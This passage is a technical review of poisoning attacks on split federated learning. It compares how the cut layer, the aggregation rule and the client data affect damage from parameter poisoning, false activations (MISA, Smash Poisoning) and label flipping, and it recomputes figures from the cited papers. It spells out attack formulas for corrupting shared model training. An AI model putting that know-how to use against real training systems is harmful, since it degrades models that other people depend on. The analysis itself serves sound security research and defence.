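Khan and colleagues attribute their results to how much of the model the attacker can manipulate, but they report no parameter counts. As a rough check, the next table compares the measured drops with the client share and distance calculated earlier for a standard VGG11, all as percentages of the FedAvg values.

| VGG11 | Client share | Calculated distance | Drop, trimmed mean | Drop, median |
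|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow cut | 0.8% | 9% | 31% | 17% |
| Middle cut | 10.4% | 32% | 87% | 93% |
| Deep cut | 48.8% | 70% | 98% | 100% |

The damage rises much faster than the share of the parameters that clients hold. Under the trimmed mean, an attacker with access to only the first two convolutional layers, which hold 0.8% of the parameters, can cause 31% of the drop seen with FedAvg. Access to the next two layers, which hold another 9.6% of the parameters, adds 56 percentage points. The remaining nine tenths of the network adds the last 13.

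The damage also rises faster than the calculated distance. The mismatch would be even greater if Khan and colleagues' VGG11 had the larger fully connected layers of the original design.

AlexNet shows a similar pattern, though its parameter counts are less certain. A common PyTorch version for small images has five convolutional layers with 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels and one fully connected layer, which fits Khan and colleagues' description. In that version, clients hold 0.9% of the parameters at the shallow cut, 13.4% at the middle cut and 99.9% at the deep cut. The drop at the middle cut is already 60% of FedAvg's under the trimmed mean and 90% under the median.

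The deep cut is at AlexNet's third pooling layer, after the last convolutional layer. If the network has only one fully connected layer, the server holds only about 2,600 of the 2.5 million parameters. If damage depended only on the client's share of the parameters, the attack would do the same damage to SplitFed as to FedAvg. The two drops do match under the median, at 29.1 and 29.19 points, but under the trimmed mean SplitFed's drop is 8 points smaller.

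The discrepancy is larger on FEMNIST. At the deep cut, the server holds only the output layer. Khan and colleagues don't give that network's layer widths, but in McMahan and colleagues' similar digit-recognition network, an output layer for 62 classes would contain about 2% of the parameters. Moving this layer from the server to the clients increased the drop under the trimmed mean from 8 to 18 points, which the number of extra parameters can hardly explain.

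The two systems also trained differently. Without an attack, the FEMNIST network with the trimmed mean reached 81% accuracy under FedAvg and 84% in SplitFed at the deep cut. With the median, FedAvg fell to 75% while SplitFed stayed about the same, at 84.9%. This is possibly because FedAvg also applied the median to the output layer, and a median can discard what only a few clients have learned, whereas SplitFed's shared server trained its output layer on every client's examples. Whatever the reason, part of the gap between SplitFed and FedAvg on FEMNIST may come from this difference in training rather than from the attacker's smaller share.

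### Why a few early layers might do so much damage

A deeper cut gives the attacker more parameters to alter, which explains why it should help the attacker, but not why it helps so early. Several explanations are possible, but all are conjectures because Khan and colleagues didn't measure the quantities involved.

Honest clients' updates may vary more in the early layers, which would let the attack move those layers further. If the accuracy drop were proportional to the total distance moved, VGG11's 31% and 87% under the trimmed mean would require the updates to vary about seven times as much per parameter in the first two layers, and five times as much in the next two, as in the rest of the network. Anyone who reran the experiment could check this by recording the standard deviations, which the attacker has to compute anyway.

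Early layers may also matter more because all later layers depend on their output. The attack changes the client-side model in every round, so the server's layers have to keep adapting to changing features. In VGG11, the shallow cut leaves six convolutional layers on the server to compensate for a disturbance in two, while the middle cut leaves four on the server. Adapting may become too hard somewhere between these two cuts.

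Accuracy also has a practical floor of about 10% on CIFAR-10, the score from random guessing, and AlexNet under FedAvg and the trimmed mean ended at 13.1%. Once an attack has brought accuracy that low, it gains little from extra parameters, which would flatten the curve at the deepest cuts. This doesn't fully explain the VGG11 result, because its accuracy under FedAvg was still 26% and could have fallen further.

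Finally, a shallow cut may help by speeding up honest training. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) found that federated learning resists poisoning better when it converges quickly, because the attacker has less time. On MNIST handwritten digits, an attack reduced accuracy by 15 points when training was slow (2,000 rounds) and by 2 points when it was fast (50 rounds). Shared-server SplitFed may train better when the cut is shallow. In Dachille and colleagues' tests on IID CIFAR-10 data, without attackers, its accuracy was 92.3% at the shallowest cut and 86.1% at the deepest, compared with 85.3% for FedAvg. If the shallow-cut networks in Khan and colleagues' earlier SplitFed experiments also learned faster, some of their resistance would come from the training algorithm.

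A simple control would separate these explanations. In FedAvg, malicious clients could poison only the first two layers of VGG11 and train the others honestly. If the drop stayed near 15 points, the number and position of the exposed parameters would explain the result. If the drop were much larger, the shared server would explain part of the result. Averaged-server SplitFed would be another control, since Dachille and colleagues found that its clean accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 changed by only 0.4 points across four cuts.

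### More and fewer malicious clients

On CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues also varied the percentage of malicious clients. Accuracy began to fall at 2% and fell sharply at 10%. For AlexNet under the trimmed mean, raising the percentage from 10% to 15% increased the accuracy drop by 11 points in FedAvg and 4 points in SplitFed.

The trimmed mean protects each parameter equally well in both systems. If honest values are normally distributed, the attack can shift a parameter by at most 0.05 standard deviations when 2% of clients are malicious, 0.21 at 10%, 0.31 at 15%, 0.42 at 20% and 0.69 at 30%. The difference between 11 and 4 points must therefore come from which parameters the attacker can reach, or from how the two systems train. The maximum shift rises smoothly through 10%, so the sharp fall in accuracy there suggests that the network tolerates small shifts but loses accuracy quickly once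 they pass a certain size.

According to Khan and colleagues, FedAvg's accuracy drop grows faster than SplitFed's with each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of malicious clients, up to 30%. That cannot be true of AlexNet's middle cut under the trimmed mean. SplitFed's accuracy there fell by about 24 points, from 34% with 20% malicious clients to about 10% with 30%, which is no better than guessing. FedAvg was already at 13.1% with 20% malicious clients, so it could fall only about 3 points further before reaching the same level. SplitFed therefore withstood more malicious clients than FedAvg at the middle cut, but its accuracy still collapsed by 30% malicious clients.

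Khan and colleagues consider 20% practical in current deployments. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) disputes such assumptions and finds that idealised experiments often overstate the risk of poisoning.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Each figure in the first table appears to come from a single pair of runs, one with the attack and one without. Khan and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 so that others could reproduce their results and, on FEMNIST, so that every run would select the same clients in the same order. This makes the comparison between cuts fairer, but the paper has no error bars, and results from one seed don't show how much the drops would vary with another.

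Other experiments give some idea of how much results vary between runs. Dachille and colleagues ran each setting three times. On IID CIFAR-10 data without an attack, shared-server accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.36 points. On strongly non-IID data, it was 0.6 to 12 points, depending on the cut. Attacks add variation too. Even after averaging three runs, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found a case in which an attacker who couldn't see the honest updates did 3.9 points more damage than one who could, which they attributed to chance.

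Differences of a few points in Khan and colleagues' table therefore mean little, so VGG11's 46 points at the deep cut and 47 under FedAvg are effectively the same. The increases of 19 to 30 points between the shallow and middle cuts are much too large to dismiss, and they appear in two networks under two rules. Wan and colleagues later reran the attack on another network and also found that it did more harm at deeper cuts.

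The two decimal places overstate the precision of the data. Subtracting the drop from the clean accuracy gives a whole number in nine of the twelve SplitFed results on CIFAR-10 (for example, 75.68 − 14.68 = 61 and 63.39 − 29.39 = 34), so Khan and colleagues probably rounded most of the accuracies under attack to whole percentages.

VGG11's clean accuracy creates a more serious difficulty, because it also changes with the cut.

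| VGG11, trimmed mean | Without attack | With attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow cut | 75.68% | 61% | 14.68 |
| Middle cut | 71.49% | 30.56% | 40.93 |
| Deep cut | 67% | 21% | 46 |
| FedAvg | 73% | 26% | 47 |

Khan and colleagues report drops in accuracy because they consider it unfair to compare accuracies under attack when the networks start from different levels. But comparing drops favours networks that start lower, because they have less accuracy to lose. VGG11 lost 1 point less at the deep cut than under FedAvg but still ended 5 points lower. The attack removed 81% of its accuracy above random guessing at the deep cut and 75% under FedAvg. An operator who cares about accuracy under attack would have been better off with FedAvg than with this deep cut. The median gives the same ranking, with 26% accuracy at the deep cut and 32% under FedAvg.

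The FedAvg figures are uncertain because an earlier study often found quite different drops in accuracy. In that study, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used the same type of attack on whole models, with the same aggregation rules, the same share of malicious clients and, nominally, the same two CIFAR-10 networks.

| FedAvg drop, in points | Khan and colleagues | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr |
|---|---|---|
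| VGG11, trimmed mean | 47 | 37.2 |
| VGG11, median | 39.5 | 34.5 |
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 49.3 | 45.8 |
| AlexNet, median | 29.19 | 40.9 |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 18 | 24.3 |
| FEMNIST, median | 8 | 30.2 |

Some difference is to be expected because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used 50 clients for CIFAR-10 and higher learning rates, and took the best accuracy reached at any point in training. On FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues had also weakened the attack. Even so, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. With a FedAvg drop of 40.9 points as the baseline, AlexNet's deep cut under the median would have prevented more than a quarter of the damage, but with a drop of 29.19 points it prevents none. For VGG11 under the trimmed mean, a baseline of 37.2 points would make the middle cut look worse than FedAvg. Comparisons between cuts are more trustworthy than comparisons between SplitFed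 and FedAvg because the cuts share the same code and training method.

One passage in the paper describes AlexNet's drop as rising from 9.05 to 41.42 points between "VGG v1" and "VGG v3". Both numbers match the AlexNet rows of the results table, so only the labels are wrong.

The claim that attacks are stronger on IID data is harder to defend, because it rests on comparing CIFAR-10 with FEMNIST, which differ in their images, networks, learning rates and the timing of the attack. When Khan and colleagues first attacked the non-IID data on the same terms as CIFAR-10, the network failed completely, which suggests the opposite. *Decoding FL Defenses* reports a more controlled test using the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. As the clients' data became more uneven, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59%, while clean accuracy fell only from 88% to 86%. If SplitFed behaves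 similarly, the IID results on CIFAR-10 may understate the danger at every cut.

In other respects, the 2022 design does well by the standards in Khan and colleagues' 2025 paper, which reviewed 50 studies of defences. About 30% of those studies relied on MNIST alone, which is so easy to learn that even a weak defence looks good, and about 40% used simple attacks. The SplitFed experiments used harder data and an attack tailored to each aggregation rule. However, they report only overall accuracy, so an attack that ruined a few classes or clients would be hard to distinguish from one that did moderate harm to all.

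### The advice to cut early

Khan and colleagues recommend the shallow cut for robustness, and note that it also suits weak devices and could speed up training. Their results support the recommendation for the attack they tested, since the shallow cut had the smallest drop in accuracy in all six comparisons and the highest accuracy under attack. Some SplitFed systems may already benefit. For example, Thapa and colleagues cut AlexNet in the same place as Khan and colleagues' shallow cut.

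The results are less useful to a designer who wants to give clients somewhat more of the network, because the experiments include no measurements between 0.8% and 10.4% of VGG11's parameters, the range where most of the protection disappears. They also can't separate the effect of the number of exposed parameters from the effect of their position in the network, so they give no reason to treat a particular percentage as safe in another architecture. A designer could reasonably conclude that giving clients the first one or two convolutional layers is much safer than giving them the first four, but not that 1% is a safe client share.

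The recommendation also covers only one of the attacker's channels, the client-side parameters. In VGG11, the shallow cut gives clients the fewest parameters but has them send the most smashed data, with 8,192 numbers per image compared with 4,096 at the middle cut and 2,048 at the deep cut. Khan and colleagues expected the amount of smashed data to affect the success of an attack through it.

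## Attacks that reach the server's layers through smashed data

Khan and colleagues poisoned only the client-side parameters, but false activations also produce false gradients in the server's layers. A client that holds less than 1% of the parameters can therefore influence the rest. *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) calls smashed data the "primary conduit" for poison in SplitFed. Wan and colleagues' MISA, named after the misalignment it is meant to cause, attacks through the smashed data and the client-side parameters at once.

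### From false activations to false gradients

Suppose the server's first layer multiplies the smashed data h by a matrix of weights W, so that z = W·h. The gradient for those weights is

∂loss/∂W = e · hᵀ, where e = ∂loss/∂z.

When the server's first layer is fully connected, each entry of its weight gradient for one example is an element of the error signal e times an activation in h, the smashed data. The client supplies h and also influences e, which the server computes from h and the label. Later layers work on values derived from h, so changing h changes their gradients too.

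If this layer is also the last one and the network uses the standard classification loss, every element of e lies between −1 and 1. The size of the client's activations, h, then limits the size of the gradient, and a client that sends activations 100 times too large can cause a gradient roughly 100 times too large. Many networks rescale each batch of activations to a standard range, which cancels this effect, so the attacker has to change the pattern of the activations instead.

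An attacker still has less freedom over the server's layers than over its own parameters. The main server computes the gradients for its layers, so the attacker can cause only those that some activations and labels would produce. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) studies a similar restriction in personalised federated learning, where each user gets their own model, and argues that supplying false data there is equivalent to sending freely chosen gradients. It also notes that users can poison a model even if they hand their data to a trusted authority that does all the training. The main server has the same role for its own layers. The paper's theorem doesn't cover SplitFed, but it is a reason not to rely on an honest server for protection.

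### Two ways to choose the false activations

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) calls attacks on the smashed data "embedding poisoning". An attacker can carry them out using the gradients that the server sends back. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed one such attack, Smash Poisoning, in *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, it uses past gradients to change the smashed data by gradient ascent, moving them in the direction that raises the loss.

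In the one-parameter example from the first section, the client sends h = 2, the label is 10, and the server's parameter is 3, so the server predicts 6 and returns the gradient r = −12. An attacker who adds 0.2·r to h sends −0.4 instead. The server then predicts −1.2, and the loss rises from 8 to 63. The gradient for the server's parameter changes from −8 to 4.5, so the server lowers its parameter instead of raising it.

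An honest server gives every client this gradient, so the attacker needs no information about other clients. The attacker receives r only after sending h, which is presumably why the attack relies on gradients from earlier steps. In their summary, Liu and colleagues add that false labels make the attack significantly stronger, but they mention no comparison of cut layers.

MISA uses averages instead. For an image with label y and smashed data x_i, a malicious client sends

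x̂_i = λ·x_i + (1 − λ)·x̄ − 1.5·δ,

where x̄ and δ are the mean and standard deviation of all the smashed data with label y that the attackers hold, and λ is 0.05. The label stays true. Suppose one activation has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 over the attackers' cat pictures. A picture with the value 2.5 becomes 1.425, and one with 1.5 becomes 1.375. Every cat thus ends up about 1.5 standard deviations too low, and the pictures keep only a twentieth of their original spread. The server learns to recognise cats from activations that honest cats seldom produce.

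Wan and colleagues chose 1.5 as large enough to do harm but small enough to escape detection. That is reasonable for a single activation, since about 7% of normally distributed values lie at least 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. But the formula lowers every activation at once, so over the whole vector, a poisoned sample lies 1.5 times as far from the class mean as a typical honest one. The poisoned samples of a class also lie close together, although the formula keeps a little of x_i so that they aren't identical. Xie and Lyu noticed dense, isolated clusters of this kind in poisoned smashed data and built their detector around them.

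An even simpler way to detect the attack may be to look for negative values in the smashed data. Most image networks replace negative activations with zero, so an honest client that cuts the network after this step can never send a negative number. Wan and colleagues treat smashed data as roughly normally distributed, so the formula can produce negative values. If an activation is 0 for four pictures in five and 1 for the fifth, its mean is 0.2, its standard deviation is 0.4, and the formula gives a value below −0.3.

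### The client-side half of MISA

For the parameters, MISA looks for the most harmful update that is no more of an outlier than some honest client's. The malicious model is w_mal = b + γ·p, as in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack, where b is the average of the honest client-side models. The attacker makes the perturbation as large as it can while

Σ_j ‖w_mal − w_j‖² ≤ max_i Σ_j ‖w_i − w_j‖²,

where i and j run over the honest clients. The left side is the malicious model's total squared distance from the honest ones, and the right side is the same total for the most remote honest client.

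The condition is simpler than it looks. For any model w and H honest clients,

Σ_j ‖w − w_j‖² = H·‖w − b‖² + Σ_j ‖w_j − b‖².

The last sum appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

γ·‖p‖ ≤ max_i ‖w_i − b‖.

The malicious model may be as far from the honest average as the farthest honest client's model is. An attacker who knows the honest models and has chosen a direction can therefore calculate γ directly, without the two-stage search that Wan and colleagues describe.

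If all honest clients are about equally far from the mean, the limit allows a shift of roughly one standard deviation per parameter. In the earlier example of ten clients under the trimmed mean, a malicious value one standard deviation too low moved the result by 0.067, out of a possible 0.083. An attacker who stays within the honest spread therefore loses only about a fifth of the effect.

MISA also varies the direction p, choosing one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's three directions each round by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The method keeps a probability distribution over each option's reward, draws a random value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. MISA measures the reward by how far the attack turned the direction of the global model.

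Wan and colleagues say they make "minimal assumptions" about what the attackers know. The attackers don't know the aggregation rule, and they control only their own data, training and uploads. Yet the formula for the client-side half of the attack contains every honest client's model, which the fed server never sends to anyone. Malicious clients could estimate what they need from their own data, but the paper doesn't describe such a step. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack worked poorly with estimates of this kind when clients' data differed, as it does in Wan and colleagues' experiments. The smashed-data half is consistent with the stated assumptions, since it uses only what the attackers collectively have.

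### How much damage MISA did

Wan and colleagues trained a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10 for 200 iterations with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The network has five convolutional layers, a global average pooling layer and a fully connected layer. They cut it at the third convolutional layer. The data were moderately non-IID, and both servers applied the same robust rule. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the drops in accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

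| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Drop, Khan and colleagues' attack | Drop, MISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 52.13% | 42.13 | 15.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.78% | 27.77 | 32.97 |
| Median | 72.79% | 30.78 | 37.86 |

MISA did 5 to 7 points more damage than the older attack under the trimmed mean and the median. It also did more damage than two attacks borrowed from federated learning. Random noise did about 1 point of damage under either rule, and updates that point against the honest average did 16.27 points under the trimmed mean and 12.26 under the median.

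The ranking reverses when the server uses Krum. Khan and colleagues' attack, tailored to that rule, brought accuracy down to exactly 10%, the level of random guessing, while MISA left it at 37%. Wan and colleagues reply that an attacker would rarely know which rule the server uses. The objection is fair, but it is no more realistic to assume that an attacker knows every honest client's model. Even without an attack, accuracy under Krum was about 20 points lower than under the other two rules.

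Under MISA, the network still classified 35% to 41% of the images correctly, though the paper describes the effect as a drastic collapse in accuracy. SplitFed's reputation for robustness rests on a comparison with FedAvg, which Wan and colleagues did not attack, so the claim that MISA overturns that reputation needs qualifying. An earlier attack by Khan and colleagues lowered VGG11's accuracy by more than 36 points at the middle cut, so MISA's loss of 33 to 38 points with three of five convolutional layers on the client is roughly in line with earlier results. MISA shows that an attacker in SplitFed has a second channel, but not that SplitFed is as easy to poison as federated learning.

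### Whether the two channels reinforce each other

Wan and colleagues also ran each half of MISA alone. These are the accuracy drops in points.

| | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashed data only | 5.90 | 4.57 | 5.56 |
| Client-side parameters only | 4.82 | 29.96 | 22.66 |
| Sum of the two | 10.72 | 34.53 | 28.22 |
| MISA, both together | 15.19 | 32.97 | 37.86 |

False smashed data alone did about 5 points of damage under every aggregation rule. The two halves of the attack together did 42% more damage than the sum of their separate effects under Krum and 34% more under the median, but slightly less than the sum under the trimmed mean. Wan and colleagues attribute the extra damage to misalignment between the two parts of the network.

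A plausible mechanism is that the second attack stops the server from compensating for the first. In the one-parameter example, an attacker who lowers the client's parameter from 1 to 0.8 reduces the prediction from 6 to 4.8, but honest training can restore it by raising the server's parameter from 3 to 3.75. False smashed data can prevent this by holding the server's parameter at 3. Nobody has measured whether this happens in a real network. If this is the mechanism, the trimmed mean should have shown the same effect.

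In other experiments, attacking both the parameters and the smashed data did no more damage than the two separate attacks added together. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on MNIST digits with 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and found this under plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median and Krum, with both IID and non-IID data. On IID data under the median, attacking the parameters lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, attacking the smashed data by 17.2 and attacking both by 17.6. Under the trimmed mean, the drops were 57.5, 3.2 and 30.1 points, so adding false smashed data to the parameter attack nearly halved the damage. Xie and Lyu's earlier results, with 10 clients, show the same pattern for all four rules.

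Those attacks used different perturbations from MISA's, and MNIST is a much easier task than CIFAR-10. Still, the two halves of MISA don't coordinate either, because neither formula uses the other's result. Wan and colleagues give no error bars, so some of the 4.5-point excess under Krum could be chance. The 9.6-point excess under the median is harder to explain by chance.

The evidence is stronger for attacks that combine false smashed data with false labels. In Xie and colleagues' IID tests with plain averaging, false labels reduced accuracy by 35.6 points, false smashed data by 3.7, and both together by 52.6, which is more than the sum of the separate losses. Under the trimmed mean, the corresponding losses were 40.4, 3.2 and 55.7 points. Xie and Lyu's results also show a combined loss greater than the sum under these two aggregation rules, which fits Liu and colleagues' account of Smash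 Poisoning. Under the median and Krum, both sets of results show a combined loss smaller than the sum.

These tests may not have used the strongest possible attack. Under the median, Khan and colleagues' attack on the client-side parameters did 8 points more damage than MISA's client-side half. Adding false smashed data to that attack might do more harm than MISA, but Wan and colleagues didn't try it. Wan and colleagues' main server also filtered the clients' gradients. Khan and colleagues' shared server cannot do this, so false smashed data could do more than 5 points of damage there.

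### Median or trimmed mean

Wan and colleagues' results contradict Khan and colleagues' conclusion that the median protects better than the trimmed mean. When Wan and colleagues reran the same attack, the median lost 3 points more than the trimmed mean, and under MISA it lost 5 points more. They still made the median their default defence, citing its good performance.

Different weaknesses in the two rules may be part of the answer. MISA's client-side half did 7 points less damage under the median than under the trimmed mean, as Khan and colleagues would expect, while its smashed-data half did 1 point more under the median. The gap for smashed data is much larger in the MNIST experiments. The next table gives the accuracy drops from smashed-data poisoning alone. The column for 10 clients contains Xie and Lyu's results, and the other two contain Xie and colleagues'.

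| Rule | 10 clients, IID | 100 clients, IID | 100 clients, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 3.7 | 18.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Median | 25.3 | 17.2 | 27.3 |
| Krum | 25.0 | 16.0 | 23.6 |

Against this attack, the median and Krum did worse than no defence, possibly because they discard most of the honest information in each round, whereas averaging lets all the honest clients help correct the server-side model. Against false parameters, the ranking in Xie and colleagues' tests was reversed, with a drop of 3 points under the median and 77 under plain averaging on IID data.

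An operator who chose the median because of Khan and colleagues' results might therefore have made the second channel more dangerous. This explanation doesn't cover Wan and colleagues' rerun of the older attack, which falsified only parameters. The 3-point gap there is small enough to be due to chance, and the uneven data may also have worsened the median's results.

### Whether uneven data help the attacker

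Khan and colleagues reported that attacks were stronger on IID data, but Wan and colleagues found the opposite on one dataset when they varied only how evenly the classes were spread over the clients. They drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α makes the mixes more alike as it grows. All five attacks they tested weakened as α increased. MISA lowered accuracy by 38 points at their usual setting of α = 1, and still by about 20 points at α = 100, where the clients' data are almost identically distributed.

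The condition on MISA's client-side half may explain the effect. It allows the malicious model to be as far from the average as the most distant honest client's model, and uneven data push some honest models far from the average, which gives the attacker more room. Khan and colleagues give nearly the same reason for the failure of their first FEMNIST run.

In the table above, uneven data also increased the damage done through the smashed-data channel under all four rules, and raised it fivefold under plain averaging. An attacker can probably do more harm through either channel when clients' data differ, as they usually do between hospitals or phones.

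### How the cut changes the second channel

Wan and colleagues tested the cut at each of the first four of the network's five convolutional layers, with the median as the defence. Every attack did more damage as the cut moved deeper, and MISA did the most at each position. Khan and colleagues' advice to cut early therefore still holds when attackers also send false smashed data, at least in this network.

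Wan and colleagues ran MISA's two halves separately only with the cut at the third layer, so the result doesn't show how the smashed-data channel itself depends on the cut. At the other positions, the growth in MISA's effect could come entirely from the client-side half, which gains parameters each time the cut moves deeper.

A client sends fewer activation values per image as the cut layer moves deeper. In VGG11, each pooling layer halves the width and height of the activations. For a 32×32 image, the standard design produces 8×8 activations with 128 channels after the second pooling layer, 4×4 with 256 after the third, and 2×2 with 512 after the fourth. If the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are spread evenly over 100 clients, each client has 500, and the two channels compare as follows.

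| VGG11 | Smashed data per image | Smashed data per local epoch | Client-side parameters per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow cut | 128 × 8 × 8 = 8,192 | 4,096,000 | 75,648 |
| Middle cut | 256 × 4 × 4 = 4,096 | 2,048,000 | 960,896 |
| Deep cut | 512 × 2 × 2 = 2,048 | 1,024,000 | 4,500,864 |

At the shallow cut, a client sends 54 times as many activations as parameters in an epoch, and each image produces more activations than the 3,072 values it contains. At the deep cut, the client sends less than a quarter as many activations as parameters. Khan and colleagues' experiments therefore tested the smaller of these two channels at the cut they recommend.

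These numbers do not mean that a shallow cut is proportionally more exposed to smashed-data poisoning. The server's convolutional layers sum contributions from all positions in the image, so many different sets of activations produce the same gradient. In averaged-server SplitFed, the malicious clients' weight in the average also stays the same at every cut, no matter how many numbers each one sends.

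When the earlier nesting argument holds, a malicious client at the deep cut can reproduce any shallow-cut attack while sending a quarter as much smashed data per image. In these cases, the narrower channel gives no protection against the best available attack.

A fixed way of altering smashed data, such as MISA's, could lose strength at a deeper cut, because it does not adapt to the activations there and fewer server layers remain to corrupt. If clients share one server-side model, a shallow cut could even be more dangerous for this kind of attack, since false smashed data would damage the only copy of nearly the whole network. Running only the smashed-data half of MISA at each cut, with and without a shared server-side model, would settle both points.

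## Label-flipping experiments at different cuts

In label flipping, a malicious client falsifies only its labels. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, tested this attack at two cuts in each of two networks and found that it did more damage at the deeper cut. They attribute this to the "greater room" that attackers have when the client holds more layers. Khan and colleagues had made a similar argument about attackers who rewrite parameters, but a client that only flips labels does not choose parameter values.

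### Three ways to choose the false labels

The first network has ten fully connected layers and classifies MNIST digits. Ten clients trained it with 5,000 images each, and the cut came after the second or the fourth layer. The second network has four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it sorts heartbeats from electrocardiograms into five types. Five clients trained it with about 2,650 heartbeats each, and the cut came after the second or the third convolutional layer. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla made 20% or 40% of the clients malicious, or two or four clients for the digits and one or two for the heartbeats.

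In the untargeted attack, a malicious client gives all its examples the same label. In the targeted attack, it relabels only the class that the network recognises best, using the label of the class recognised second best. The distance-based attack also relabels one class, but gives each example the label of the training example that differs most from it, measured pixel by pixel for images. If the image least like a certain 1 is a 5, the 1 is labelled 5.

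The untargeted attack falsifies far more labels than the other two. When 40% of clients are malicious, it falsifies about 36% of all MNIST labels, whereas relabelling one digit falsifies about 4%.

### Accuracy at the two cuts

With 40% malicious clients, the untargeted attack lowered the heartbeat network's accuracy from 88.87% to 33.87% at the shallower cut and from 88.89% to 26.50% at the deeper one. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.46% to 89.86% at the shallower cut and from 96.54% to 86.06% at the deeper one. The table lists all the accuracy drops in percentage points, recalculated from the published accuracies.

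| Network, malicious clients and cut | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20%, shallower | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| MNIST, 20%, deeper | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, 40%, shallower | 6.60 | 5.11 | 5.69 |
| MNIST, 40%, deeper | 10.48 | 5.96 | 7.98 |
| Heartbeats, 20%, shallower | 1.88 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Heartbeats, 20%, deeper | 13.89 | 1.47 | 9.12 |
| Heartbeats, 40%, shallower | 55.00 | 5.68 | 12.20 |
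| Heartbeats, 40%, deeper | 62.39 | 6.27 | 13.43 |

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla report each drop as a percentage of the original accuracy, so the 55-point drop appears as 61.89%. Five of their 24 percentages don't match the accuracies beside them. For the heartbeat network at the deeper cut, they report a drop of 71.31%, but the accuracies give 70.19%. An accuracy of 25.50% instead of 26.50% would produce their figure exactly, so one digit is probably wrong. A similar error would explain the mismatch for the distance-based attack on heartbeats at the shallower cut, where the true drop may be 10.20 points instead of 12.20. One MNIST accuracy appears as 06.09%, which must be a misprint of 96.09%. None of these errors changes which cut did worse.

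Accuracy fell more at the deeper cut in all twelve comparisons, but the difference varied widely: it was 12 points for untargeted flipping by a single heartbeat client and less than 1 point for targeted flipping with 40% malicious clients. The heartbeat network lost 55 points at its shallower cut, which doesn't fit Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's statement that accuracy is "not greatly affected" when the client has few layers.

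The layer widths are not reported, so the share of parameters that clients hold at each cut is unknown. If every hidden layer of the digit network had 128 units, the clients would hold 50% of the parameters at the shallower cut and 64% at the deeper one, because the first layer is so large with 784 inputs.

### Why the cut shouldn't matter

A malicious MNIST client controls 5,000 labels wherever the cut layer is placed. It trains its layers by the ordinary procedure, so holding more layers gives it no further choices. At every cut, the false labels also affect all layers of the network through the loss.

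In the one-parameter example from the first section, the false label −10 caused an error of 16 and a server gradient of 32. The client's gradient is then 16 × 3 × 2 = 96. A FedAvg client that trained the whole network on the same false label would compute the same two gradients, because the chain rule works for any label.

If averaged-server SplitFed meets the conditions for equivalence with FedAvg, the same flipped labels produce the same network at every cut. Dachille and colleagues use this equivalence to prove a bound on averaged-server training that doesn't depend on the cut. Their proof allows each client to have its own data and loss function and doesn't require the labels to be correct, so it also covers clients that flip labels.

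A robust rule on the fed server alone would break this argument, but Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's fed server used a plain average.

### Whether a shared server could explain the difference

With a shared server, the equivalence fails and the cut can matter. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla don't say which variant they used. Their background section describes a main server that works with all clients in parallel and aggregates the parameters into a global server-side model, which suggests the averaged-server variant. Without an attack, moving the cut changed accuracy by only 0.08 points on MNIST and 0.02 on heartbeats. This is weak evidence for the same variant, because two well-trained networks can reach similar accuracies even if they were trained differently.

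Even with a shared server, a deeper cut might reduce the damage from label flipping. In *Data Poisoning Attack by Label Flipping on SplitFed Learning*, Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta (2023) compared the averaged-server and shared-server variants under targeted attacks and found the averaged server more robust most of the time. They also found that untargeted flipping reduced accuracy more than targeted flipping, as Zahir-Ismail and Shukla did later. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* reports that in Gajbhiye et al.'s CIFAR-10 experiments, class recall (the percentage of a class's examples that the network classifies correctly) fell by 12.58% with 10% malicious clients and by up to 47.31% with 50%. Their three experiments examined the threat from flipping, the server variant and the type of attack, but not the position of the cut.

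As the cut in shared-server SplitFed moves deeper, more of the network is averaged and less is shared, until the system becomes FedAvg when the cut reaches the last layer. A deeper cut therefore brings the system closer to the variant that Gajbhiye and colleagues found more robust.

The order in which the server processes clients also suggests that a shallow cut is more vulnerable to label flipping. A client that gives every example the same label looks to the server like a client with only one class, and a shared server favours the classes of whichever clients it processes last. Tirana and colleagues found that with very uneven data, overall accuracy rose and the gaps between classes narrowed as the cut moved deeper, because fewer layers depended on the order. Their experiments had no malicious clients, so applying this result to label flipping is an extrapolation. However, shared-server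 networks often train better with a shallow cut and may resist false labels better as a result. The position of the cut could therefore matter when the server is shared, but these effects don't clearly predict the difference that Zahir-Ismail and Shukla measured.

### Chance and differences in the code

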